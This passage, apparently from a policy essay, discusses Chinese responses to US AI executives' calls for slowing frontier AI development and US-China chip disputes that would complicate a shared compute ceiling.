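In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed slowing down. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was also answering a question about claims that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, so his reply was not only about slowing down. On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told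 a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). Gao is an adviser and was not announcing government policy.

These statements fit poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China wants arms control to slow its rivals. Beijing has promoted international AI institutions, as they say, but it did not take up American executives' call for a slowdown.

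The two governments also disagreed over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A compute ceiling would require the two governments to track chips together. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
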